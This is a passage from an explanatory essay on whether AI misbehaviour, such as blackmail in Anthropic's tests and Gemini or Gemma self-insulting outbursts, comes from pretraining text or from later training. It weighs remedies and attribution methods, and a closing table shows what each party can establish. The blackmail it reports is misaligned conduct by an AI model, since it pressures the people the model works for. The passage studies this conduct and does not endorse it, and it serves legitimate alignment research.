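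None of this involved removing hostile portrayals of AI from the corpus. Adding good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, just as calm examples can reduce outbursts from any source. Kutasov and colleagues also cut misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 3% using chat data alone, by training on responses that explained the ethical reasons for refusing. A successful remedy therefore doesn't identify the cause, since the chat data would point to post-training and the stories to pretraining.

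The evidence against the other two explanations also has a gap. Behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, but the researchers had used environments that target harmlessness, which they considered the most likely to improve it. That run couldn't show whether training on coding or other skills had made blackmail more likely. The closest removal experiment, in *Alignment Pretraining*, used models much smaller than Claude.

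About 12,000 of Anthropic's stories showed characters with good "mental health", who managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic doesn't report whether the models also became less self-deprecating, but this would be easy to test with repeated rejections.

### Attribution as a guide to decisions

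Even if a full ranking of training documents takes a lot of compute and leaves the cause uncertain, it could help a developer choose training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues that attribution should be judged by whether it improves such decisions. The ranking itself is useful mainly for the model that produced it, but a property that the top documents share, such as self-insults after a failure, could become a rule for choosing data for other models.

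Matlin and colleagues propose testing such a rule on a new corpus against methods that need less computation, such as a simple classifier. Every method would get the same total computing budget, including any computation used to discover the rule. Matlin and colleagues' position would be wrong if rules from attribution didn't beat the other methods. They report no experiments of their own.

By this standard, tracing outbursts through a pretraining corpus may not be worth the effort. Training on a few hundred preference pairs made Gemma much calmer, even though no one knew where its despair came from. But that doesn't show whether models learned the outbursts by imitating their training data. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between which data contributed to a behaviour and which change in the data would help. They also point out that a successful change doesn't prove the explanation that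 inspired it.

### What each party can establish

In the table, "provable" means that a direct test could settle the claim, apart from statistical uncertainty. "Supportable" means that evidence could make the claim more or less likely. The outsider and Google study Gemini, while the open-model researcher studies a model such as OLMo whose training records have been saved.

| Claim about the model being studied | Outsider | Open-model researcher | Google |
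|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rejection makes outbursts more common | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| The training corpus contains the suspected text | Supportable | Provable | Provable |
| An outburst's exact wording occurs in the training corpus | Supportable, from old public text | Provable | Provable |
| Particular documents made an outburst more likely | Out of reach | Supportable by ranking | Supportable by ranking |
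| Removing the suspected text from pretraining makes outbursts rarer | Out of reach | Provable by retraining | Provable by retraining, at great cost |
| Reinforcement learning rewarded self-insults | Out of reach | Provable | Provable, if Google kept the attempts and rewards |
| Despair in model-written training data goes back to human writing | Out of reach | Supportable | Supportable |
| An effect found in a small model also occurs in this one | Out of reach | Provable by retraining | Provable by retraining, at great cost |
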